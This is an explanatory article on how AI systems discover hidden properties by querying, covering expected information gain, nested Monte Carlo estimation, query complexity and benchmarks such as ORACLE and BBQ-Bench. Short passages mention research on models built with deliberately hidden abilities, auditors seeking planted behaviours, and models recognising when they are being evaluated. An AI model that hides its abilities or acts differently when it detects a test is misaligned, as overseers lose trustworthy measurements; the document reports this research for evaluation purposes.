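# How efficiently AI systems find out hidden properties of an environment, and how to measure it

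## What does it mean for an AI system to find out a hidden property by asking?

In active elicitation, an AI system finds out a hidden property of its environment by choosing queries and observing the answers. The property may be a mathematical function that the system can run but not read, the rules of an unfamiliar game, a physical law in a simulator, or a behaviour that researchers have planted in another AI model. The system sees only the results of its actions, and each action uses time, money or one of a limited number of tries. Efficiency is how much the system learns relative to what it uses.

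The problem is older than language models. Statisticians face it when they design experiments, psychologists have given it to people in studies since at least 1960, and machine-learning researchers have studied it for decades as active learning. Language models now choose the queries themselves instead of following a programmed rule, and how well they choose has to be tested.

### A hidden threshold

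Suppose a function f takes a whole number x from 1 to 16 and returns 1 if x is at least t and 0 otherwise, where t is also a whole number from 1 to 16. The system knows all of this except the value of t.

The hidden target is what the system must identify, here the function f or, equivalently, t. The hypothesis class is the set of targets considered possible before any query, which here has 16 members. A query is an input the system chooses, such as x = 8, and the answer is what the environment returns, f(8). The query budget is the largest number of queries the system may make, say six. Finally, the system is tested on whether it has identified the target, either by stating t or by predicting f on some inputs.

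A system can pass a prediction test without having found the right threshold. Suppose t = 9 and the test inputs are 1, 2, 15 and 16. A system that wrongly concluded that t = 5 would get full marks, as would one that chose any other threshold from 3 to 15. Only a test that includes both 8 and 9 can distinguish t = 9 from every other threshold.

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same parts in a general form. Its benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 hidden environments, including circuits, ciphers and mechanical systems. On turn n, the model M uses all earlier inputs and answers to pick an input, $x_n = M(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}, y_{n-1})$, and receives $y_n = f(x_n)$. After a fixed number of turns, it must predict the output of f for inputs it has not tried. The questioning is adaptive because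 each input can depend on earlier answers, unlike in a list of questions written in advance.

### One round of the loop

Yin and colleagues trace this way of working to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who described inquiry as a cycle of forming a hypothesis from observations, working out what to observe next, and revising the hypothesis when the result comes in. Deciding when to stop adds a fourth step to each round.

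With the threshold function, the system first proposes hypotheses, the thresholds 1 to 16. It then chooses the query x = 8, because the answer would be 1 for half of the thresholds and 0 for the other half. The answer is 1, so t is at most 8, and the system updates by crossing out 9 to 16. Last, it decides whether to stop. A guess among the eight remaining thresholds would be right one time in eight, so it continues, perhaps with x = 4.

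Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If the system assumes from the start that f checks for some arithmetic pattern, such as evenness, it can choose sensible queries and reason correctly but still never find t, because t is not among the possibilities it considers. Wu, Zhang and Zhang observed this failure in BBQ-Bench, their benchmark of 20 hidden functions. One of the functions counts the letters in a string that come later in the alphabet than their neighbours. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 concluded early that only the repetition of letters mattered, not which letters they were, and it was still pursuing a wrong hypothesis after 100 queries.

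A system can also go wrong by asking one-sided queries, even when its hypotheses are fine. Suppose the threshold t is 3 and the system's current guess is 5. It tries 7, 10 and 14, gets the predicted 1 each time, and grows more confident. Only x = 3 or x = 4 could expose the mistake. The psychologist Peter Wason described this habit in people in 1960. He told participants that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and had them propose further triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of the task on eleven language models, counting a model with and without written-out reasoning as two. Without special prompting, every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. Prompts to consider opposites or the rule's complement raised the average discovery rate from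 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. The models that answered directly gained little or nothing.

A query that fits the current guess can still refute it. If t is 9 and the guess is 5, then x = 7 fits the guess but returns 0, so the guess is wrong. This is impossible only when the true rule covers everything the guess covers, as Wason's very broad rule usually did. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their measure by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad too.

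Updating can also fail on its own. A system might see f(8) = 1 and later propose t = 11. In another BBQ-Bench task, the function shifts each letter of a string by an amount that depends on the letter's alphabetical rank. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings already in alphabetical order, where each letter's rank matches its position, and concluded that the shift depended on position. It did not try an unsorted string until its 19th query, and then missed that the result contradicted its conclusion.

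Deciding when to stop is the step that benchmarks most often handle for the system. After f(8) = 1 and f(4) = 0, the thresholds 5 to 8 remain possible, so a system that stops there and announces 6 will be wrong three times in four. A system that keeps asking after it has identified t wastes questions. ORACLE cannot reveal either fault because exploration always runs for the full number of turns. BBQ-Bench cannot either, because its software tests the model after every round and ends the run once the model passes. Wason's participants had to decide for themselves when to announce a rule, and 6 of the 29 were right the first time.

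These cases show that a model can do well at one step and badly at another, but they are weak evidence of how often current systems fail, because the models tested are a year or more old. They also show that a score for final answers is hard to interpret, because it can rise while the model's queries get worse by another measure. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting queries fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

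### From crossing out to probabilities

Crossing out hypotheses is enough when answers are exact and all the candidates are equally plausible. The general method gives each hypothesis a probability. The prior is the set of probabilities before an answer arrives, the posterior is the set afterwards, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

$$P(t \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, t)\,P(t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{16} P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s)}$$

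Here P(t) is the prior probability of threshold t, and P(y | x, t) is the probability that query x returns answer y if the threshold is t. The denominator makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. For example, each threshold starts with probability 1/16, and the query x = 8 returns a 1. That answer is certain under thresholds 1 to 8 and impossible under thresholds 9 to 16. Each of the first eight therefore now has probability 1/8 and the rest have probability 0, which is the same result as crossing out thresholds 9 to 16, as before.

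If the environment instead returns the wrong answer one time in ten, the same query and answer give each of the lower eight thresholds a probability of 0.1125 and each of the upper eight 0.0125. No threshold has been ruled out, and later answers could still raise the probability of t = 12. The posterior from one round is the prior for the next.

Entropy puts a number on the uncertainty that remains. For probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

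$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Sixteen equally likely thresholds have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The exact answer at x = 8 brings this down to 3 bits. The unreliable answer brings it down only to about 3.47, so the noise has cost roughly half of what the query could have taught.

Entropy depends on the candidates' probabilities as well as their number. Suppose the system gives t = 1 a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 15 thresholds. The entropy is then about 2.95 bits, although all 16 thresholds are still possible. If the system asks about x = 1 and receives a 0, it rules out t = 1 and is left with 15 equally likely thresholds, so the entropy rises to 3.91 bits. A good query can therefore leave the system less certain after a particular answer, which is one reason why the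 usual standard, expected information gain, averages over the possible answers before any of them is known.

Language models seldom state a prior, so in practice the evaluator who computes the entropies chooses one, often by treating all hypotheses as equally likely. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta uses such a distribution to average query counts, without assuming that hypotheses are really distributed that way. According to Dasgupta, a learner that really believes its prior may stop once the surviving hypotheses, weighted by that prior, largely agree about the remaining inputs. A learner that uses the prior only for averaging can't justify stopping on those grounds.

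### Choosing data and receiving it

Most machine learning is passive, meaning the learner receives labelled examples that somebody else selected or drew at random. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) defines active learning as learning in which the learner chooses the data it learns from by querying an oracle, such as a human annotator.

The threshold function shows how many examples a learner can save by choosing its own queries. Suppose t is 9 and the learner receives random values of x from 1 to 16, possibly repeated, with their answers. It can be sure of t only after seeing both x = 8 and x = 9. On average, it takes 8 examples to see one of them and 16 more to see the other, for a total of 24. A learner that chooses its own queries and halves the candidates each time needs four queries.

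The gap between learning from random examples and choosing what to ask widens with the size of the problem. For a threshold anywhere on the real line, Dasgupta notes that a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples to bring its error rate down to ε. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same case to illustrate an exponential saving, because binary search needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand. Language models can find this strategy without help. One BBQ-Bench function returns 1 when x is greater than 58. Google's Gemini 3 Pro first found that the output never fell as x rose, then searched for the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range.

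Other hypothesis classes allow no such reduction in queries. Suppose the hidden function returns 1 at exactly one of the 16 inputs and 0 everywhere else. There are again 16 hypotheses and 4 bits of entropy, but now each query that returns 0 rules out only one hypothesis. The system may need 15 queries, and no order of asking is better than another. Dasgupta proved a similar result for functions that return 1 on exactly d of m inputs, where d is at least 2 and m is at least 2d: every strategy needs at least m/8 queries on average. Fifteen queries would be a poor result on the threshold function but may be unavoidable here, so a query count is hard to interpret without knowing the hypothesis class.

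Work on active learning also differs from tests of language models in what it evaluates. It evaluates a rule that researchers wrote, usually for picking items from an existing pool, whereas tests of language models evaluate the model's own choices as it composes its inputs. Wu and colleagues add that their hidden functions follow compact rules, such as whether a number is prime, while active learning more often deals with categories like pictures of cats. With compact rules, the difficulty lies much more in finding a few informative queries than in collecting many labels.

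### Two senses of "elicitation"

In AI safety, "elicitation" more often refers to something evaluators do to a model. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, uses it for the practices, from careful prompts to external tools, that bring out the full range of what a model can do, to avoid underestimating it. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, recommended at least basic fine-tuning (further training on a task), suitable tools and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model work in steps). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now commit to state-of-the-art elicitation methods. Elicitation can be hard. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models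 with deliberately hidden abilities and then tried to recover them; only fine-tuning worked for the most resistant model on a programming task.

All of that is capability elicitation, in which people draw abilities out of an AI system. Active elicitation is when the system itself draws facts out of its environment. Measuring how well a system asks can involve both. For example, the prompts that raised Jhaveri and colleagues' models from 42% to 56% were capability elicitation, used to draw out the models' ability to ask. Without those prompts, the score understated what the same models could do.

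Safety evaluators measure active elicitation largely because much of research consists of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI research and development among the potentially dangerous capabilities that need assessment. Tests with hidden functions are an easy substitute for experiments, although Wu and colleagues grant that their benchmark may correlate only weakly with actual research. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) comes closer to actual research. Its agents choose experiments in four simulated scientific settings, and in three of them they see only anonymous variable names and numerical ranges, which leaves them little to recall from textbooks.

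The same skill matters for AI auditors, which look for hidden behaviours in other models. The benchmark AuditBench tests these systems. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) treats a closely related problem, in which an evaluator picks prompts one after another to tell which of several candidate models is behind an interface. The candidates form the hypothesis class, and each prompt is a query.

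Evaluators also want to know whether an agent can discover facts about its own situation that nobody has told it, such as whether it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the research group IAPS cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, against 72% for its predecessor. That figure is only indirectly relevant to active elicitation, because it does not distinguish between recognising a test from the text provided, which requires no queries, and discovering it by probing the surroundings.

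## How much information is a query expected to give?

A system has to choose its query before it sees the answer, so it cannot rank queries by what they turn out to reveal. It can, however, list the possible answers, work out how likely each one is and how much uncertainty each would leave, and take an average. The expected information gain (EIG) of a query is the average fall in entropy. For a query x about a hidden threshold t,

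$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(t) - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H(t \mid x, y)$$

Here H(t) is the current entropy over the thresholds, H(t | x, y) is the entropy left after query x gets answer y, and P(y | x) is the probability of that answer, averaged over the thresholds still possible.

With the 16 equally likely thresholds, the query x = 8 lowers the entropy from 4 bits to 3 whatever the answer, so its EIG is 1 bit. The query x = 1 returns a 1 one time in 16, which identifies t = 1 and gains all 4 bits. Otherwise it rules out a single threshold and gains only 0.09 bits, so its EIG is about 0.34 bits. The query x = 16 returns a 1 for every threshold, so its EIG is zero.

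### Uncertainty about the answer

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to compute. Start by writing the EIG as an average over every combination of threshold and answer:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_{t,y} P(t, y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{P(t \mid x, y)}{P(t)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals P(y | x, t) / P(y | x). Putting this into the formula and splitting the logarithm gives

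$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_t P(t)\, H(y \mid x, t)$$

H(y | x) is the entropy of the predicted answer, which measures how unsure the system is about what the query will return. The sum is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if the system knew the target t. A good query therefore has an answer that the system can't predict now but could predict if it knew the target.

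When answers are exact, t determines the answer, so the sum is zero and the EIG equals the entropy of the predicted answer. At x = 8, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the EIG is 1 bit. At x = 1, the probability of a 1 is 1/16, so the EIG is 0.34 bits, as before. A query with two possible answers has an EIG of at most 1 bit, although a lucky answer can give more.

In the environment that gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the entropy of the predicted answer at x = 8 is still 1 bit. But even a system that knew t would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because the answer might be wrong. The EIG is the difference, 0.53 bits, which matches the fall in entropy from 4 bits to about 3.47.

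| Query | EIG, exact answers | Entropy of predicted answer, 10% wrong | EIG, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| x = 4 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| x = 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| x = 12 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| x = 16 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

At x = 16 the answer is somewhat unpredictable, but only because of the errors, so it carries no information about t. The error rate is the same for every query here, so subtracting 0.47 bits from each leaves the ranking unchanged. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, point out that when the noise is constant, the best query is the one with the least predictable answer. This rule fails if some queries are noisier than others. If the environment answered at random for x = 7, 8 and 9 and without error for every other x, x = 8 would still have the least predictable answer, but its EIG would be zero. The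 best queries would be x = 6 and x = 10, each with an EIG of 0.95 bits.

Noise can also make a repeated query informative. With exact answers, asking about x = 8 a second time has an EIG of zero. With 10% errors, after a first answer of 1, a second query at x = 8 has an EIG of 0.21 bits because the first answer may have been wrong. Querying x = 4 instead is still better, with an EIG of 0.53 bits.

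These later values come from the same formula, with the latest posterior in place of the original prior. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) shows that, on average, the EIGs of successive queries add up to the EIG of the whole sequence. However, choosing the query with the highest EIG at each step (greedy selection) does not always produce the highest total.

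### The same query under another prior

EIG depends on the prior as well as the query. The system described earlier gives t = 1 a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 thresholds. For this system, x = 1 is the best query, with an EIG of 1 bit, while x = 8 has an EIG of 0.84 bits. An evaluator who assumed that all thresholds were equally likely would judge x = 1 to be a poor choice.

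The realised information gain is the fall in entropy after a particular answer. It is +2.95 bits if querying x = 1 returns a 1 and −0.95 bits if it returns a 0. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

Some researchers define the gain from a single answer differently. *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (2026), a study of how to choose the intensity of the next stimulation in experiments on the nervous system, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior:

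$$\mathrm{KL}(x, y) = \sum_t P(t \mid x, y) \log_2 \frac{P(t \mid x, y)}{P(t)}$$

The divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved and is never negative. In the example, it is 1 bit for either answer. Averaged over answers, the divergence and the fall in entropy always give the same EIG, so the same query is best under either definition. The two definitions can score individual answers differently, as with the unlucky 0, which scores −0.95 bits by the fall in entropy and +1 bit by the divergence.

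### From Lindley to modern experimental design

The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He built it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and meant it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) note in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that statisticians still call it Lindley's measure. In information theory, it is the mutual information between the hidden target and the answer.

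In 1972 Lindley made the measure part of a general theory of design, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*. The theory, now known as Bayesian experimental design, has three ingredients: a prior over the hypotheses, a model of how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, and a utility, which is a number expressing how good it is to have made query x and received answer y when the truth is t. The best query maximises the expected utility

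$$U(x) = \sum_{t,y} P(t)\, P(y \mid x, t)\, u(x, y, t)$$

EIG is the expected utility of a query when the utility is the information gained. Other utilities give other criteria. For instance, an experimenter who wants a single good estimate of t can use the negative squared error as the utility. *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) brought the criteria then in use together in this framework, so that a researcher could justify a criterion by the purpose of the experiment.

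Machine learning researchers took up the idea in the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, used it to select training data for a learner. He considered it an advantage that the choice of data doesn't depend on the tests or decisions that will follow. He also warned that the method's main weakness might be its assumption that the hypothesis space is correct. Researchers now discuss this problem as misspecification.

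For decades, the main obstacle to using EIG was the difficulty of computing it. Rainforth and colleagues describe EIG as the most common and typically the best-performing objective in Bayesian experimental design, but they say this difficulty has often kept people from using the method at all. Much of their review covers ways around it.

### Estimating EIG by simulation

With 16 thresholds and two answers, a few lines of arithmetic give the exact EIG. If the hidden target is a set of continuous quantities, such as the constants in a physical law, and the answer is a measurement, the sums become integrals that usually have no closed form. The obvious alternative is simulation, which statisticians call Monte Carlo estimation. The difficulty is that the formula contains P(y | x), the overall probability of an answer, which is itself an average over all hypotheses. Estimating it takes a simulation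 inside the simulation, hence the name nested Monte Carlo:

1. Draw a hypothesis θ from the prior and simulate an answer y to the query x under that hypothesis.
2. Calculate P(y | x, θ), the probability of that answer under θ.
3. Draw M new hypotheses from the prior and average the probability of the same answer y under them. This inner average estimates P(y | x).
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 3 and take the logarithm.
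5. Repeat the whole procedure N times and average the logarithms.

As a formula, with θ′ for the new hypotheses,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{P(y_n \mid x, \theta_n)}{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y_n \mid x, \theta'_{n,m})}$$

With few inner samples, the estimate tends to be too high. For the midpoint query with 10% errors, the true P(y | x) is 0.5, but with M = 1 the inner average is either 0.9 or 0.1. An inner average of 0.9 lowers the estimate by 0.85 bits, while one of 0.1 raises it by 2.32 bits, so the errors don't cancel. The expected estimate is 1.27 bits, more than double the true 0.53 and more than any yes/no query can provide. It falls to 0.90 bits with M = 2, 0.58 with M = 10 and 0.54 with M = 100. Raising N doesn't remove this bias, because it only averages more terms that have the same bias.

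The bias can change the ranking of queries because it differs between them. In the example, the bias at x = 16 is zero for any M, because each answer has the same probability under every hypothesis. Huan and colleagues show a case with four unknown parameters in which the bias is largest where the answers are most informative, which hides the location of the best experiment. An evaluator who uses such estimates to judge a system's queries could therefore prefer the wrong query, and should check that the ranking stays the same as M grows.

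Using more inner samples increases the computation, which grows with N times M. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) derives how fast the error shrinks. For sufficiently smooth problems, the best split makes M proportional to the square root of N. Even then, cutting the typical error tenfold takes about a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times as much for ordinary Monte Carlo.

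The same paper includes a way to avoid nesting when a query has only a few possible answers. It estimates the probability of each possible answer once, from a single large set of hypotheses, and adds up the results, instead of starting a new inner simulation for each simulated answer. This suits yes/no tests, even when there are many hypotheses. For problems with many possible answers, Rainforth and colleagues describe a method that picks the number of inner samples at random and weights the results so that the bias cancels on average. Some draws need very many samples, but the method recovers the ordinary rate of improvement.

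Variational methods replace the inner simulation with a learned approximation. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) presents several, of which two are especially useful together:

- One trains a model q(y | x) to predict the answers and uses it in place of P(y | x). Except for sampling error, the result can't be below the true EIG, because an inaccurate prediction makes the answers more surprising on average than they should be.
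- The other trains a model q(θ | x, y) to infer the hypothesis from the answer and uses it in place of the posterior. Its result can't be above the true EIG, again except for sampling error, because an inaccurate inference recovers less information than the answer contains.

For the noisy midpoint query, if the learned predictor gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the upper estimate is 0.56 bits. If the learned posterior gives the half of the thresholds favoured by the answer a total probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the lower estimate is 0.48 bits. The true value of 0.53 bits lies between the two, so neither estimate can be off by more than the gap between them.

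These methods are faster because they use one learned approximation for all N simulated answers, so the computation grows with N plus M, where M is now the number of evaluations used in training. If the approximation is too simple to match the true distribution, no amount of simulation removes the resulting error. A hybrid method in the same paper uses the learned posterior only to decide where to draw the inner samples of a nested estimate. It is somewhat slower, but it converges to the true EIG even when the learned posterior is wrong.

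### Information about what?

So far the information has concerned the whole hidden target. Often only part of it matters. If z is the quantity of interest, the definition carries over with z in place of t:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_z(x) = H(z) - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H(z \mid x, y)$$

The change can reverse the ranking of queries. In the earlier prediction test with the inputs 1, 2, 15 and 16, every threshold from 3 to 15 gives identical outputs. Let z be those four outputs, and suppose that answers are exact. The query x = 8 has an EIG of 1 bit about t but only 0.19 bits about z, because it mostly separates thresholds that give the same test outputs. The query x = 2 has an EIG of 0.54 bits about both t and z. A system preparing for this test should ask about x = 2, while a system that has to name the threshold learns more from x = 8. A benchmark that grades predictions but scores queries by information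 about the rule would use two different standards.

Huan and colleagues give the example of a source at an unknown place in a square with sides of length 1, releasing a substance that spreads out and drifts towards the top right. The experimenter may take one measurement with one sensor, and should place it about 0.2 units from the centre to locate the source. Predicting the later concentration at a particular spot requires a quite different position, which depends on the spot.

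Machine learning models, too, are usually meant to make predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* criticises the common practice of choosing data for their information about a model's parameters, because it ignores which inputs the model will later face and can favour data of little relevance. It proposes measuring the expected gain in information about predictions instead. This measure is better if the evaluator knows what the system will have to predict, but measuring information about the parameters remains appropriate if the system must state the rule itself.

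Narrowing the target makes the estimation harder. The simulation must now average over the unknowns left out of the target, both when it calculates the probability of an answer given z and when it calculates the answer's overall probability. The numerator and the denominator are therefore both estimated averages. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) shows that the resulting bias can go in either direction, so one can no longer assume that a nested estimate tends to be too high.

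### What an answer is worth

Even information about the right quantity may be useless if it does not change what anyone does. Decision theory measures the usefulness directly. The value of information of a query, or more precisely the expected value of sample information, is the expected utility of the best action after seeing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action without it:

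$$V(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x) \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, t) \mid x, y] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, t)]$$

where a is an action and u(a, t) is its utility if the threshold is t.

Suppose the system may place or decline a bet after one exact query about the 16 thresholds. The bet wins 1 point if t is 2 or more and loses 5 points if t is 1, while declining scores zero. Without a query, the bet is worth 15/16 − 5/16 = 0.625 points on average, so the system should take it.

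The query x = 8 has the highest EIG, 1 bit, but its value is zero because the system bets whatever the answer is. If the answer is 0, t is at least 9 and the bet is safe. If the answer is 1, there is a one in eight chance that t = 1, but the bet is still worth 7/8 − 5/8 = 0.25 points. The query x = 1 has an EIG of only 0.34 bits, but it reveals whether the bet would lose. The system can then decline a losing bet, which raises its expected score to 15/16 and makes the query worth 0.3125 points.

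Measuring information about the quantity of interest doesn't fully remove the mismatch. Let z indicate whether t = 1, the only fact that affects the bet. The query x = 8 still has an EIG of 0.07 bits about z because it shifts the probability that t = 1, but the shift is too small to change the decision.

Value is in the same units as the stakes, so one can compare it with the cost of asking. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) describes the value of information as the most that a rational decision-maker should pay for the data. In the example, the system should pay up to 0.3125 points for x = 1 and nothing for x = 8. No other query or set of queries could be worth more than x = 1, because it settles everything that matters. This maximum is the gain from knowing the truth outright, which *Value of Information* (2017) calls the expected value of perfect information.

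EIG is a value of information for one kind of decision. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, treated the scientist's final report as the decision. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) describes this setting as a sequence of moves in which the experimenter picks an experiment, sees the result, reports a probability distribution over the hypotheses and receives a reward that depends on the truth. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true hypothesis, the value of an experiment equals its EIG. With 16 equally likely thresholds, an honest report earns log₂(1/16) = −4. After an exact answer at x = 8, it earns log₂(1/8) = −3, a gain of 1. Bernardo's result is a reason to use EIG when the aim is to report accurately what remains uncertain, or when nobody can say in advance what the findings will be used for.

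Tests of AI systems more often score a single final answer as right or wrong, which can rank queries differently from EIG. Suppose a system has one exact query left before it must name t. After x = 8, it guesses among eight thresholds and is right one time in eight. After x = 1, it knows t in one case of 16 and otherwise guesses among 15 thresholds, so it is again right one time in eight overall. Every query from x = 1 to x = 15 gives the same chance. Choosing x = 1 therefore has an EIG regret (the shortfall from the best available EIG) of 0.66 bits but does not reduce the system's chance of passing the test.

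## What is the smallest number of queries that could suffice?

To judge a query count, an evaluator needs to know how few queries could have been enough. The simplest estimate comes from counting. Suppose there are N hypotheses, every query has K possible answers, and the answers are exact. After T queries, the system has seen one of at most $K^T$ sequences of answers, and it can name only one hypothesis for each sequence. To be sure of identifying the target, it therefore needs $K^T \ge N$, or

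$$T \ge \frac{\log_2 N}{\log_2 K}$$

With 16 possible thresholds and two possible answers per query, the lower bound is 4 queries, and halving the candidates with each query achieves it. The same bound follows from expected information gain (EIG) if the N hypotheses are equally likely, because the system has to gain log₂ N bits in total and no query with K possible answers has an EIG above log₂ K bits.

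Allowing some failures hardly lowers the bound. According to *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017), learners that choose queries partly at random and may fail one time in four still need at least log₂ N − 1 yes/no queries. For the thresholds, that is 3 queries.

The average number of yes/no queries cannot be lower than the entropy of the prior in bits. The uneven prior used earlier, which gives t = 1 a probability of one half, has an entropy of 2.95 bits. A system that asks about x = 1 first and then halves the rest needs 2.97 queries on average, but may need five. Halving from the start always takes four. The better strategy depends on whether the evaluator cares about the average or the worst case.

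### When counting gives too low a number

The counting bound is achievable only if queries can keep dividing the remaining hypotheses fairly evenly among the answers. The 16 functions from earlier that each return 1 at a single point don't allow this. Their bound is also 4, but the worst case is 15 queries. If all 16 targets are equally likely, the average is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + 15 + 15}{16} \approx 8.4$$

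The 15 appears twice because, after 14 zeros, one more query shows which of the last two functions is the target. Even a system allowed to fail one time in four needs 11 queries here.

A better bound for such cases considers how many hypotheses a query is sure to remove. Let m be the largest number that any query removes whatever the answer. An opponent who answers the queries without fixing a target in advance can hold the system to m removals per query, so the system needs at least (N − 1)/m queries. For the single-point functions, m is 1 and the bound is 15. For the thresholds, m is 8 and the bound is only 2, so it is worth calculating both bounds and taking the larger. (Bshouty's version has N in place of N − 1, which would give 16 for the single-point functions, one too many.)

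ORACLE contains a more natural case, a puzzle in which the player guesses an eight-letter word and receives one of three marks for each letter, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible patterns of marks. With a dictionary of about 5,000 words, the counting bound is one query. But one guess could identify the word only if every word in the dictionary produced a different pattern, which is hardly possible when most words share few letters with the guess. Yin and colleagues put the worst case at two or three guesses.

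The exact minimum is the query complexity of the class, meaning the number of queries that the best adaptive strategy needs in the worst case. For a small class C, one can compute it by working backwards. It is zero if C has one member, and otherwise

$$Q(C) = 1 + \min_x \max_y Q(C_{x,y})$$

where $C_{x,y}$ is the set of hypotheses in C that return answer y to query x. The word "adaptive" matters. A system that had to fix its list of queries in advance would need 15 for the thresholds, because only x = 8 distinguishes t = 8 from t = 9, and likewise for every other neighbouring pair.

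Computing the smallest number of queries is usually infeasible for large classes. Bshouty cites a proof that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. An evaluator often has only a lower bound from an argument like the ones above and an upper bound from a strategy that works.

### Learners and teachers

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) considers a teacher who knows the target and chooses examples that rule out every other hypothesis. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples this teacher needs for the hardest target. Two examples, f(8) = 0 and f(9) = 1, are enough to teach the threshold t = 9. No threshold needs more, so the teaching dimension of the thresholds is 2. For the single-point functions it is 1, because the teacher can show the input that returns 1.

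A learner needs at least as many queries as a teacher needs examples, so Goldman and Kearns concluded that query complexity is at least the teaching dimension. If a strategy identifies the target, its queries and answers have ruled out every alternative, and a teacher could have presented those same queries and answers as examples.

The ORACLE paper has this the wrong way round. In an appendix on the minimum number of queries, Yin and colleagues state that query complexity is at most the teaching dimension. The single-point functions refute this, with a query complexity of 15 and a teaching dimension of 1, and so do the thresholds, with 4 and 2. The correct relation is

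$$\max\left(\mathrm{TD},\ \frac{\log_2 N}{\log_2 K}\right) \le Q \le \min(|X|,\ N-1)$$

where TD is the teaching dimension and |X| is the number of possible inputs. An evaluator who trusted the reversed version would expect one query where 15 may be unavoidable. Yin and colleagues don't use it in their estimates for individual tasks, so the mistake doesn't affect those.

Adding a single function to a class can also raise its teaching dimension sharply. Goschin (2012), in *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again*, adds the function that always returns 0 to the single-point functions. To teach this function, the teacher must show every input, since any input left out might be the one that returns 1. With 16 inputs, the teaching dimension rises from 1 to 16, while the query complexity rises only from 15 to 16.

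Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, introduced the extended teaching dimension (ETD), which follows query complexity more closely. For each possible pattern of answers, including patterns that no hypothesis in the class produces, there is a minimum number of inputs needed to leave at most one hypothesis that matches the pattern. The ETD is the largest of these minimums. For the single-point functions, it is 15, the number of inputs needed for the all-zeros pattern.

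Query complexity can't be below the ETD, because a strategy that receives such a pattern of answers must still end with at most one hypothesis. For yes/no queries, Bshouty also gives an upper bound:

$$Q \le \frac{\mathrm{ETD}}{\log_2 \mathrm{ETD}} \log_2 N + \mathrm{ETD}$$

The thresholds have an ETD of 2. With this and the counting bound, we can place their query complexity between 4 and 10 without finding the best strategy.

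### The minimum depends on the assumed class

All these numbers depend on the choice of hypothesis class, and most tasks have more than one reasonable choice. In BBQ-Bench, for example, Gemini 3 Pro identified the hidden function 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3 in four queries, which Wu and colleagues describe as the minimum for a cubic.

Four is correct if the coefficients can be any real numbers. After queries at three inputs a, b and c, one could add any multiple of (x − a)(x − b)(x − c) to the function without changing an answer. But suppose the system knows that the coefficients are whole numbers between −499 and 499. Then the single query x = 1000 is enough, if the environment accepts it:

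$$6 \cdot 1000^3 - 9 \cdot 1000^2 + 2 \cdot 1000 + 3 = 5{,}991{,}002{,}003$$

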